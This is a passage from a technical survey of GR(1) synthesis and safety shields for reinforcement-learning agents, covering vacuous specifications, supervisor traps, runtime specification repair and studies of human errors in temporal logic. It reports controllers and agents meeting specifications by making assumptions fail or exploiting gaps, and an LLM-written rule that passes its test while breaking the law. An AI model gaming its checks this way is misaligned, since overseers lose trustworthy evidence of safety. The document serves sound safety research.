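The controller can satisfy the implication either by fulfilling the guarantees or by making the assumptions fail. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* notes that the second strategy is formally correct but is not what the designer intended.

This happened with a Lego forklift in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016). An early specification contained two assumptions about a sensor that detects whether the forklift is at a station. The first was that the sensor reading does not change while the forklift is stopped. The second was that the forklift eventually leaves the station if it drives forward. Both are reasonable, but in some cases the forklift stopped and did not move again. A short run shows how the controller can use the two assumptions against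 each other:

| Step | Sensor | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At a station | Drive forward |
| 1 | Still at the station | Stop |
| 2 and later | At the station, because the forklift is stopped | Stay stopped |

If the forklift drives forward at step 0, then stops at step 1 and never moves again, one assumption requires the sensor to clear eventually and the other rules that out. The environment cannot satisfy both, so the implication from assumptions to guarantees is true whatever the guarantees require. Even if they include "keep delivering cargo", the forklift satisfies the specification by standing still from step 1 onward.

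The forklift paper credits Klein and Pnueli with the term "well-separated" for environments whose assumptions the system cannot force to be false. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) turns this definition into a test. The test keeps the assumptions unchanged, drops the initial and safety guarantees, and replaces the progress goals with "false", which no controller can achieve. The ordinary GR(1) algorithm then checks whether the system can still win from some state that the environment can reach while obeying its initial and safety assumptions. If the system can win, it can do so only by making the assumptions fail, so the specification is not well-separated.

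In the forklift run, the system wins this modified game from step 1 by staying stopped. The environment could have prevented this by clearing the sensor immediately after step 0, so the system can't force a violation from the start. Maoz and Ringert's classification separates such cases from those the environment cannot avoid. Their tool also computes a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. Here the core contains both assumptions, since the environment could satisfy either one alone. They ran their tools on 79 specifications and found that the problem was common.

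### What the strict reading prevents

Ehlers and Raman (2014) explain in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* that GR(1) synthesis uses a strict implication instead of the ordinary "if … then". Under strict implication, the system must not violate its guarantees before the environment has violated its assumptions.

The difference matters when the system can later cause its assumptions to fail. Suppose a drone must never enter a no-fly zone, and its specification assumes that the battery never runs empty and that each minute in the air uses one unit of charge. Under the ordinary implication, the drone could cross the zone and then stay in the air until the two assumptions can't both be true. The whole run would then satisfy the specification despite the crossing. Strict semantics forbids the crossing because the assumptions still held when it happened.

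It allows the drone to stay in the air until the battery is empty, after which the specification requires nothing more of the drone. It also does not help with the forklift's progress goals, because the second forklift assumption is that something will eventually happen, and that assumption does not fail at any definite step. The forklift must keep obeying its safety guarantees indefinitely, but it never has to deliver any cargo.

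In the shield game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the game moves to a "paradise" state, where the system player wins, as soon as the environment departs from the abstraction. Without this state, the environment player could win by making the water rise 50 litres in a second, and no shield would exist. As under strict semantics, the property can fail only after the environment has departed from the abstraction.

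The agent cannot exploit a correct abstraction here, because the abstraction permits every response the real environment can make. But suppose the abstraction is faulty because the modeller reasoned that a full tank can't get any fuller and included only levels up to 99 litres. The system player then wins whenever the tank overflows, because an overflow counts as a departure from the model. The upper limits of 93 and 97 disappear, and the shield lets the agent leave the valve open at 99 litres. G(level < 100) is still in the specification, but it is vacuous because the model already rules out overflow.

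### Robot supervisors that never reach their goal

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) shows how a plausible assumption can go wrong in a complete robotics system. The software it describes synthesizes supervisors, programs that decide what a robot does next. A supervisor activates a capability such as "move" or "grab", waits for it to report completion or failure, and then chooses again. The study covers four domains: a coffee maker, a puzzle about ferrying animals across two rivers, a simulated robot that fetches bread and butter, and a quadcopter that flies through gates. The coffee maker and the fetching robot each come in two versions, for six comparisons in total.

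The goal of most of these supervisors is to finish the task. As stated, no supervisor can guarantee this, because the environment may report failure forever. Conner and colleagues compare two ways to make the goal achievable:

- Fair-Outcome adds an assumption about the environment for each capability that can fail. It is GF(active → X completed), where "active" means that the supervisor is activating the capability.
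- System-Goal leaves the environment alone and weakens the supervisor's goal to GF(goal ∨ some attempt fails).

The Fair-Outcome assumption is meant to ensure that repeated attempts eventually succeed, but it also holds if the capability is inactive infinitely often. When the supervisor must log each failure before retrying, "move" is inactive during logging, so the environment can satisfy the assumption while making every attempt fail. For the river puzzle and the fetching robot, this meant that no supervisor could guarantee success, and synthesis showed that the specification was unrealizable.

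The natural repair is to keep track of attempts that haven't completed. Conner and colleagues add a "pending" flag, which the supervisor sets when it activates a capability and clears only when the capability completes. The assumption becomes GF(pending → X completed), and the logging step no longer satisfies it. Synthesis now succeeds, but the supervisor can make the assumption impossible for the environment to satisfy. If it activates "move", the attempt fails and it never activates "move" again, the flag stays set because an inactive capability can't report completion. The supervisor then no longer has to finish the task.

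The synthesized supervisors satisfied their specifications without doing what was meant. In one supervisor for the fetching robot, three states formed a closed cycle in which the robot repeatedly tried to place an item and never moved again. Conner and colleagues found twelve such traps in that supervisor. For the simpler version of this robot, they ran 44 trials with the flag, varying how they encoded the capabilities and the order in which they declared the variables, and all 44 supervisors contained a trap.

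| Domain | Fair-Outcome without flag | Fair-Outcome with flag | System-Goal without flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, with failures | Usable supervisor | Usable supervisor | Usable supervisor |
| Two rivers | Unrealizable | Usable supervisor | Usable supervisor |
| Fetching robot | Unrealizable | Trap | Usable supervisor |
| Fetching robot, with doors | Unrealizable | Trap | Usable supervisor |
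| Quadcopter | Usable supervisor | Trap | Usable supervisor |

"Usable" here means the supervisor passed the study's structural checks and the software could turn it into an executable program. The basic coffee maker is absent because none of its capabilities can fail. For the fetching robot with doors, the Fair-Outcome results cover only one of the two encodings because the other did not finish within ten hours.

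The usual output of synthesis did not reveal the trap. For the simpler fetching robot, peak memory use with the flag was within 6 per cent of the System-Goal version's, and the computation took 1.4 to 2 times as long. Conner and colleagues tried adding a goal that requires the supervisor to keep activating any pending capability, but synthesis returned the same supervisor with the same trap, because making the assumption false releases the supervisor from all its progress goals, including the new one.

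System-Goal avoids the problem by weakening the guarantee. Its goal also counts as met if attempts keep failing forever, so it guarantees recurring success only if the total number of failures is finite. If a robot's unreliable gripper keeps failing, the robot could satisfy its specification indefinitely while the bread stays in the kitchen. Conner and colleagues recommend System-Goal as a practical default for their software, and their evidence supports that narrower claim.

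These supervisors do not learn or receive rewards, and their traps violate a progress goal, which a shield for a pure safety property does not have. The fault carries over most directly to shields that also enforce liveness goals under assumptions, such as the GR(1) shields of Georgescu and colleagues. If such a shield counts a forced violation of the assumptions as a win, it need not block the actions that lead there. The synthesis algorithm earned no reward by abandoning the delivery, but a learning agent could earn more reward that way, for instance if its reward penalizes energy use and standing still uses little energy.

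### Remedies and their limits

Testing for well-separation before synthesis would have flagged every specification in which Conner and colleagues found a trap, but it also flagged several that gave usable supervisors. Some of these warnings came from the wording of an assumption. The fetching robot's specification assumed that the robot never carries two items at once. The test drops the supervisor's guarantees, including its rule against grabbing while already carrying something, so it found states in which the robot carried two items. When Conner and colleagues reworded the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one, this warning disappeared in all seven configurations they compared, and five of them became well-separated. The supervisors did not change, so the two that had traps still had them.

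The test can also be slow. For a hand-written specification of the fetching robot with doors, it had not finished after 12 hours, whereas checking realizability took about 65 minutes.

Another remedy is to change what counts as a correct controller. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* adds a requirement called non-conflictingness, which means that at every point in a run, the controller must leave the environment some way to meet its liveness assumptions. The forklift could then pause at the station but could not stop there for good. No rewording of the GR(1) formula can express this requirement, so enforcing it takes a different synthesis algorithm. A controller may still satisfy it while leaving the environment only a single, unlikely way to meet those assumptions.

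In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) synthesize "kind" controllers, which do not prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where they could. The paper also offers faster heuristics for detecting specifications that let a controller do this. If a specification is realizable only because the controller can prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, no kind controller exists and the designers have to revise the specification. Conner and colleagues leave a comparison with kind controllers to future work.

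Both methods keep the controller from causing an assumption to fail, but an assumption can also fail on its own, as when a pipe delivers more water than the model allows. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* argues that correctness in the usual sense is a very incomplete account of what people want from a system. One of the aims it proposes is that a system should fulfil its guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions do not hold. A tank controller built on this principle would still shut the valve as the water neared the top after an unexpected surge. The original shield construction does not require this, because the system player has already won once an assumption fails. Georgescu and colleagues tested another response, which is to repair the assumptions at runtime.

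Conner and colleagues instead audit each supervisor after synthesis. Their auditor treats the supervisor as a graph and searches for cycles from which no path leads to a recurring goal. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and the largest supervisor in the study had 677 states. The software does not build an executable program from any supervisor in which the auditor confirms such a cycle.

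The audit shows that a path to the goal remains open from every state. A supervisor can pass the audit and still loop forever if the environment never allows the transition out of the loop. The result also depends on the goal the designers specify. For the quadcopter, they counted either "finished" or "failed" as reaching the goal, so an aborted mission satisfies it.

A shielded agent would be harder to audit than a synthesized supervisor, which is a finite graph with a known response to every outcome. The agent's learned policy may be a neural network that is still changing. An auditor could examine every action the shield permits and confirm that the agent can always still reach the goal, but whether it ever does depends on what it has learned.

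## Experiments with shielded agents and what they can detect

Researchers usually test a shield by training one agent with it and another without it, then counting how often each breaks the safety property. The shielded agent normally has few violations or none. But the count usually covers the same property the shield enforces, so it is a limited test for hazards the property omits.

### Drones, lava and a patrolling adversary

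The review by Könighofer and colleagues contains two demonstrations with a simulated drone that delivers packages in a city represented as a grid. In the first, the drone must not collide with a building or with a second drone. The shield uses a model in which the second drone tries to crash into the first, so the guarantee holds however the second drone flies. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each collision, and a small penalty for each step. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too and earned a similar reward.

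The second demonstration replaces the other drone with wind, which has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. The only hazard is crashing into a building. Three shields limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and lower limits led to fewer crashes. The agent without a shield learned the shortest and narrowest route. Agents with a limit of 0.03 or 0.05 also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. They learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent. The agent with a limit of 0 flew round the buildings and ended with a lower reward.

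In June 2026 Pranger and Könighofer ran similar comparisons in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with added dangers. In one world the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, and in the other it must avoid a patrolling adversary. They averaged each result over five runs.

| Experiment | What the shield enforced | What the researchers counted | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones | No collision with the other drone or a building | The same collisions | None |
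| Drone in wind | Risk of hitting a building within 20 steps at most 0, 0.03 or 0.05 | Crashes into buildings | Fewer with lower limits |
| Slippery tiles | Risk of ever entering lava at most 0.01 or 0.001 | Falls into lava | A small number |
| Patrolling adversary | No risk of being caught | Times caught | The agent avoided the adversary persistently |

The unshielded agent on the slippery tiles reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. This supports the paper's conclusion that good task performance does not imply safety.

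In each experiment the reward also penalized the event the shield guarded against, so the shield, the reward and the count all relied on the same list of hazards. If people also wanted the drone to avoid a school playground, flying over it would not have affected any of the three. The MiniGridSafe software also generates the shield's model directly from the test environment, which removes most sources of error in the model. This allows a clean test of how shielding affects learning, but the designer of a real system has to write both the property and the model.

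### What a count of zero can establish

Suppose a shield gives an absolute guarantee for a property φ, and its model and labels are correct. Let Z be the event that the shielded agent never violates φ during the experiment. The correctness theorem makes Z certain whether or not φ is complete:

P(Z | φ covers every hazard) = P(Z | φ omits a hazard) = 1

By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one of them. Z is equally probable whether or not φ is complete, so observing it does not change the odds that φ is complete, however many runs there are. If a shield permits some risk, the researchers may count a few violations, but these are still violations of φ.

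*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) tested its shields from a million random starting points, for 1,000 steps each, and every run satisfied the specification. One specification prohibited a wet robot from going to its charging station until it had visited a drying area or waited three steps to dry naturally. The runs show that the robot followed this rule, but they are no evidence that three steps are long enough for a robot to dry.

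The test did provide evidence about the model, which the software had learned from data. A serious error in that model could have led the shield to permit an unsafe action, which would have been counted as a violation. Counting violations exposed the wrong oxygen model in Seaquest, described earlier. It is also informative when a shield offers only approximate protection. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents on Atari video games to earn high rewards with as few violations of a given safety formula as possible, so the number of violations measures how well the method works, though not whether the formula was the right one.

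### Forty-three properties for Atari games

In an earlier Atari study, listing the hazards took a lot of judgement. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and called their choice "highly subjective". They included whatever they thought a highly reliable agent should always manage. In Assault, for example, the player must not overheat the gun by firing too often. In Bowling, one property treats every failure to score a strike as unsafe, though most people would call scoring a strike every time a high standard of play rather than a safety requirement.

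The researchers found the games' memory hard to interpret, so they labelled states using the number of lives, the score and the screen's pixels. For the overheating property, a program had to examine pixels of specific colours in specific places. They describe this as by far the most laborious and error-prone kind of labelling. Their safety properties could not cover hazards that did not affect the lives, score or pixels.

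The first experiment tested trained agents without a shield, starting each game from 30 different states. All the agents violated 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties held for every agent. Agents with higher rewards tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50 per cent.

Their shield runs the game's emulator forward a few steps instead of using a model of the game. It discards every action that has no safe continuation, and the agent takes the remaining action it ranks highest. If no action has a safe continuation, the agent does what it would have done without the shield. With a look-ahead of five steps, the two agents they shielded satisfied all the "shallow" properties, which are those an agent can still satisfy by acting differently within the last ten frames. Avoiding overheating is one of these, because the agent can stop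 firing.

The shield could not enforce many other properties. For one agent, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run, both with and without the shield, and for the other agent 21 did. In Bowling, for example, an agent that misses all the pins made its mistake hundreds of frames earlier. Looking that far ahead is impractical because n available actions give up to n^H paths of length H. With Atari's 18 actions, there are up to 1.9 million paths of just five steps.

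Because this shield could fail, the count showed where its look-ahead was too short. The count could not have revealed labelling errors, because it and the shield both used the same labelling program. If that program had misread the heat bar in Assault, the shield would have let the gun overheat and the count would not have included it.

### Scores that the shield does not guarantee

An omission can become visible if researchers also measure something the shield does not enforce. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated robot that navigates to a target using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They recorded collisions and how often the robot reached the target. They deliberately withheld the lidar data from the most revealing of their five agents, although the shield could still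 use it.

| Setting for the agent without lidar | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 22% | 78% |
| Shield against collisions | 40% | 0% |
| Shield against collisions and loops | 47% | 1% |
| The same, with replacement actions closest to the agent's choice | 69% | 1% |

With the first shield, the robot never collided, but in 60 per cent of runs it failed to reach the target because it oscillated in front of obstacles until time ran out. Kim and colleagues therefore added a clause that forbids the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a certain period.

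The new clause recovered only part of the lost performance. It raised the success rate by 7 percentage points, while choosing better replacement actions raised it by 22. For the best-trained agents, which rarely needed the shield, all the differences were small. The few remaining collisions happened because the lidar did not detect every obstacle, so the collision count did reveal a fault here, but it was in the sensing rather than the property.

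A success rate reveals only omissions that interfere with the task. A robot that scratches the floor on its way to the target still counts as successful. To detect such damage, researchers have to score behaviour against a separate statement of what people want. *AgentSpec* (2025) did this for rules that a language model had written to make a self-driving car obey six traffic laws. One rule limited the speed to under 30 km/h only in the fast lane, so the car could pass a test of whether it obeyed the rule and still break the law in the other lanes.

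### Shields with a guarantee left out

The mine pump experiments by Georgescu and colleagues come closest to testing deliberately incomplete shields. Two of their shields, described earlier, each enforced only one of the high-water and methane guarantees. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about which shield enforced which guarantee, but the evaluation results make it clear. One shield kept the high-water guarantee and violated the methane guarantee in every run, and the other did the reverse.

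These shields were baselines in a study of a different problem, which is what to do when an assumption about the environment fails. Here the assumption that high water and methane never occur together held only during training. Georgescu and colleagues repaired the specification while the agent was running, in five steps:

1. A monitor notices that high water and methane have occurred together and pauses the agent.
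2. An inductive logic programming system, which learns logical rules from examples, takes the record of the run as an example that the assumptions must allow. It weakens the assumptions accordingly, here by dropping the one that failed.
3. A synthesis program checks whether a controller can still meet the guarantees. It cannot, because the two guarantees now conflict.
4. The synthesis program produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat every controller. The learning system weakens the guarantees until this no longer counts as a failure, which may take several rounds. The high-water guarantee becomes G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).
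5. The synthesis program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

The baselines included two controllers that do not learn, an agent trained with the standard algorithm DQN, and DQN agents behind various shields. Two more baselines used CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, algorithms that train an agent to respect constraints without a shield. Each learning agent trained for 200,000 steps with ten random seeds.

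| Controller or agent | Success in training | Success in evaluation | Reward in evaluation | Actions overridden in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 | – |
| DQN without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | – |
| DQN, high-water guarantee only | 0% | 0% | −669 | 1% |
| DQN, methane guarantee only | 0% | 0% | −814 | 40% |
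| DQN, both guarantees, no repair | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| DQN, both guarantees, repair at runtime | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 1% | −691 | – |

Only the repaired shield kept its agent compliant after the change, and that agent earned much more reward than the fixed controller with the repaired specification. The shield without repair allowed the agent's choice whenever the two guarantees conflicted. Its agent spent 99 per cent of the evaluation within the winning region, but every run contained at least one violation.

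The last column shows that the methane shield overrode 40 per cent of its agent's actions. Methane is also present about 40 per cent of the time, since the simulation's switching probabilities give (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/4) = 0.4. The agent therefore seems to have tried to run the pump almost every time methane was present. It kept the guarantee only because the shield intervened, and a designer who relied on the 100 per cent compliance with this guarantee would not see how dangerous the learned policy was.

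### What repair can add and remove

Repair at runtime cannot add a missing requirement. Georgescu and colleagues prove that every run that satisfied the original guarantees also satisfies the repaired ones. The set of allowed behaviours L(φ) can therefore grow but never shrink, so a hazard that the original guarantees allowed is still allowed after any number of repairs.

The success rate for the mine pump also depends on the repair, because Georgescu and colleagues scored every agent against the repaired guarantees that the adaptive shield enforces after the change. The perfect score of the agent with this shield shows that the software detected the problem and repaired the shield in time. Operators who considered flooding the greater danger would have counted the same agent as failing whenever high water and methane occurred together.

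In the video game Seaquest, repair removed requirements that the score did not measure. The agents trained for 10 million steps, with five random seeds. The specification included an oxygen requirement and also required the submarine to keep rescuing divers at four depths. According to the repair log, when oxygen began to run out faster than the specification assumed, the software first removed that assumption, then found the specification unrealizable and deleted the requirements to rescue divers at the two greatest depths.

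The adaptive agent then scored 100 per cent, because success meant only that the oxygen never ran out. Georgescu and colleagues explain that they left the divers out of the score because a shield cannot enforce that kind of goal. A reader could learn from the log, but not from the success rate, that the software had given up two of the four rescue goals. The agent's average reward also hints at this, at 59 compared with 76 for an agent whose shield used the repaired specification from the start. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also never ran out of oxygen, but they earned only 20 and 22 because they played very cautiously.

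Sharks and enemy submarines can also hit the player's submarine. The specification does not mention them, but they may have distorted the measurements of oxygen safety. After the oxygen change, agents with uncorrected shields spent 71 per cent of their time in the winning region, compared with 83 per cent for the unshielded agent. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the unshielded agent was less skilled, so an enemy hit it before oxygen became a problem.

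### Hazards whose positions become known at runtime

Designers can predict some omissions from a safety specification. For example, the designer of a robot for unfamiliar buildings knows there will be obstacles but not where they will be. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues compute a shield for such cases without fixing the unsafe regions in advance (*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, 2025). The designer supplies a finite set of possible safety requirements, and the requirement that applies at any moment is a combination of some of them.

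In Corsi and colleagues' simulation, the robot can see a square area around itself, which the coarsest version of the model divides into 400 cells. Obstacles may fill any combination of these cells, so covering every combination would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. They compute only one shield for each cell, as if that cell contained the only obstacle.

When the robot sees obstacles in several cells, the program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields permit. This can leave some positions with no permitted action, such as when avoiding one obstacle requires a left turn and avoiding another requires a right turn. The program then removes every action that could lead to such a position, and repeats this until every remaining position has at least one permitted action.

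New obstacles may appear at the edge of the robot's view, so the shield treats everything beyond the visible square as unsafe. The robot must therefore always be able to stay within the area it can see. If newly visible obstacles leave the new shield without a safe action, the robot keeps using the previous shield, which is still valid because the obstacles do not move.

The advance computation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. At runtime, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The slower updates still took much longer than one step of the simulated robot, which lasts a tenth of a second. Corsi and colleagues tested 70 random navigation problems but left safety out of the performance comparison because the shields are safe by construction. They noticed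 that the robot sometimes got stuck.

A dynamic shield can handle a hazard that the specification left out if the hazard is a combination of regions the designer provided for and the sensors detect it in time. The designer therefore has to anticipate the kind of hazard but not its location. In this experiment, the designer can leave the number, position and shape of stationary obstacles unspecified. The shield's safety proof does not cover a person walking across the room, because it holds only if nothing except the robot moves. A glass door that the sensor cannot detect is also a danger, as is a wet floor if the software does not classify it as an obstacle.

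### The missing experiment

Few experiments deliberately give a shield an incomplete or wrong property and then measure the harm. In the mine pump baselines, the agent without a shield also failed every run of the full task, so these baselines cannot show whether an incomplete shield makes the omitted hazard more or less frequent than no shield.

An incomplete shield may accidentally keep the agent away from a hazard that its specification omits, as in the earlier example of the alternating valve. It may also keep the agent alive longer, as may have happened in Seaquest, and so give it more time to encounter the hazard.

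Tests of language-model agents without shields already provide one part of the missing experiment. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) used small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one, a box blocks the shortest route, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible. The shortest route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of only 35, while a detour that leaves the box movable earns 43 on both.

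Gallego let the agents revise their own instructions between rounds. Agents that considered only the visible reward typically ended with 45 and 35, so they scored higher on the visible reward than agents that took the detour. Agents that also received a warning after each dangerous action typically found the detour. The warnings came from the hidden score, so they could not have revealed a hazard that the score omitted.

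The hot-water tank would suit a test with shields. Researchers could compute one shield from the intended formula and others from the faulty versions described earlier, such as the one without the valve clauses and the one with two seconds instead of three. They would train agents with each shield and with no shield, using a reward based only on energy use. They would count every overflow, dry tank and early valve change, whichever shield was in place. The simulation could also record the water temperature, which none of the formulas mentions, so that the test includes a hazard without a label.

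The main result would be how often each omitted hazard occurs with the faulty shield, compared with the correct shield and no shield. Five training runs, as in the drone and MiniGridSafe experiments, might be too few. If an omitted hazard occurred in 45 per cent of runs, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that it occurred in none of the five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Faults that researchers plant may differ from the mistakes that designers make. A more realistic version of the experiment would have one group write the property from an informal description of the tank and another group list the harms to count without seeing that property.

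## Experiments on people who read and write temporal logic

Researchers who want to plant realistic faults in a shield's specification can use mistakes that people made in experiments. A talk on robot planning prompted one series of such experiments. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though the audience knew some LTL. Two computer scientists did notice it and wondered how common such mistakes are. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports what they found.

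### Translating between English and LTL

The study ran in four rounds. In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and a program favoured those that produced the most disagreement. Three more groups then answered the questions that had exposed the most mistakes: 57 students on the same course, 29 researchers, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. All 29 researchers had used or studied LTL before, and 22 worked in formal methods.

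The participants judged whether a given run satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and translated English sentences into formulas. The subject matter was simple, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

| Group | Wrong answers, LTL into English | Wrong answers, English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

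Writing a property for a shield requires translating English into LTL, the hardest of the three tasks. But these percentages do not estimate how often people get an ordinary requirement wrong, because the questions were ones that had already caused trouble. People would probably have less trouble with a clause such as G(level < 100).

The English sentences also caused some of the errors. When a sentence said that the blue light "will turn on", some students wrote a formula that required the light to be off first, which is a reasonable reading. Of the roughly 134 wrong formulas from the 2021 students, 18 were right under this kind of reading. Counting those as correct would still leave an error rate of about 41 per cent.

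### The commonest errors and their effect on a shield

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G, which occurred in 47 of those 134 wrong formulas and in 7 of the researchers' roughly 16. Without the outermost G, a clause covers only the start of a run, as in the example of the tank that could overflow. A missing inner G is harder to notice. For example, the rule that a heater must stay off permanently once an alarm has sounded is written G(alarm → G ¬heater). Without the second G, the shield lets the heater come back on as soon as the alarm stops.

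Readers tended to make the opposite mistake. The formula red → XXX red means only that if the light is on at the start, it must be on three steps later. Four of the researchers' answers and four of the 2022 students' answers described it as a rule for every moment. A reviewer who reads in a missing G this way will approve a formula from which the writer has dropped it.

The formula p U q ("p until q") requires q to happen at some point. Greenman and colleagues found that half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 in 2022 confused "until" with "weak until", which also allows p to hold forever without q happening. Suppose a pump must stay off until someone resets it, and the designers write ¬pump U reset. No controller can guarantee that someone will reset it, so synthesis fails and the designers learn that something is wrong. The weak version is a safety property, and a shield can enforce it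 by keeping the pump off.

Other participants thought p has to stop when q begins. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, illustrate this with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. The formula "on U destination" allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives. A designer who expected the motor to stop would get no warning from synthesis, and the shield would let it keep running.

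Several students also misused "until" with G, writing G(red) U ¬red for a light that stays on until it goes off. Under the usual definition, this formula holds whenever the light is off at the start, because "until" is then satisfied immediately. If the light is on at the start, the formula can't be satisfied, because the light would have to stay on forever and also go off. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but that is true only in the second case. A synthesis program would therefore either report failure or produce a shield that enforces nothing after the first moment.

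Many participants wrote the right constraint for the wrong moment. For "x and then y", for example, they wrote x ∧ y, which requires both at once, instead of x ∧ X y. A similar mistake in the tank's warning clause, G(warning → X close), might be hard to notice. The intended clause lets a shut valve open when the tank holds up to 88 litres. Without the X, the valve has to be shut in the same second as the warning, and the limit drops to 86 litres. With an extra X, the limit rises to 90. All three resulting shields keep the tank from overflowing, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart.

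Researchers and students both made a more damaging error. When asked to express that the red light is on in exactly one state, they wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that the light is on at some point and off in every later state. This formula also allows the light to be on earlier. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

If we replace the light with a drone that must release a load exactly once, a second release violates the intended requirement as soon as it happens, so a shield can block it. But however many loads the drone has released, it could still satisfy the wrong formula by releasing one more and then stopping for good. That makes the formula a liveness property, so a shield that enforces only safety would not intervene.

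### Judging whether a specification is safe

Reviewers of a shield's specification have to consider every behaviour it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this. The title stands for both signal temporal logic and "Surprisingly Tricky Logic". Signal temporal logic adds time limits and numerical measurements to operators like those of LTL. For example, F with the interval [0, 30] means "at some time between steps 0 and 30".

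The 62 participants were mostly members of the public, plus some people from formal methods research groups. After instructions and practice questions, each of them judged 30 specifications for a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue side had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. The participants had to choose between three answers:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
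- Some plan that satisfies it loses.
- No plan can satisfy it.

In the terms used earlier, they had to decide whether L(φ), the set of behaviours the formula allows, lies within the intended set I.

Participants answered 45 per cent correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one would have scored about 50 per cent, more than the average participant.

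Participants were more likely to approve a bad specification than to reject a good one. They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one. For example, a specification that only requires blue to reach the flag within 30 steps allows many winning plans, but it also allows blue to stay at the flag and never bring it home. For a shield, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because it leaves a hazard unguarded, while a wrong rejection mostly wastes time.

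Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, though familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28). An expert's confident approval is therefore weak evidence that a specification is right.

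Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. Length and nesting had no significant effect on accuracy either, although all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

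These results contradict the common claim that temporal logic is easy for humans to interpret. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented it as interpretable, explainable or transparent to humans, and found 25. Three cited social science research to support the claim, and none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

### Making reviewers produce examples

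The same laboratory then tried to raise accuracy by making people work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL* (here short for "Still Tricky Logic"), gave 55 people ten specifications each for a similar game and asked them to judge each one valid or invalid. A control group answered directly. The other participants first had to draw example runs on the grid, either three winning runs to approve a specification or one losing run to reject it. For some of the participants who drew runs, a program blocked any run that broke the specification.

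| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With about 14 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the study could easily have missed a small gain. It does rule out a large gain, even though drawing runs nearly doubled the time people spent.

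The overall accuracy of 65 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent, because guessing now gave 50 per cent rather than 33. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight people who had given up on the task, which probably raised the average.

The runs that people drew help explain why the exercise did so little. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. But people who drew correct runs could still reach the wrong conclusion. When a specification allowed blue to lose, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that obeyed it. These participants understood the constraints well enough to find runs in which blue won, and then approved the specification because of those runs.

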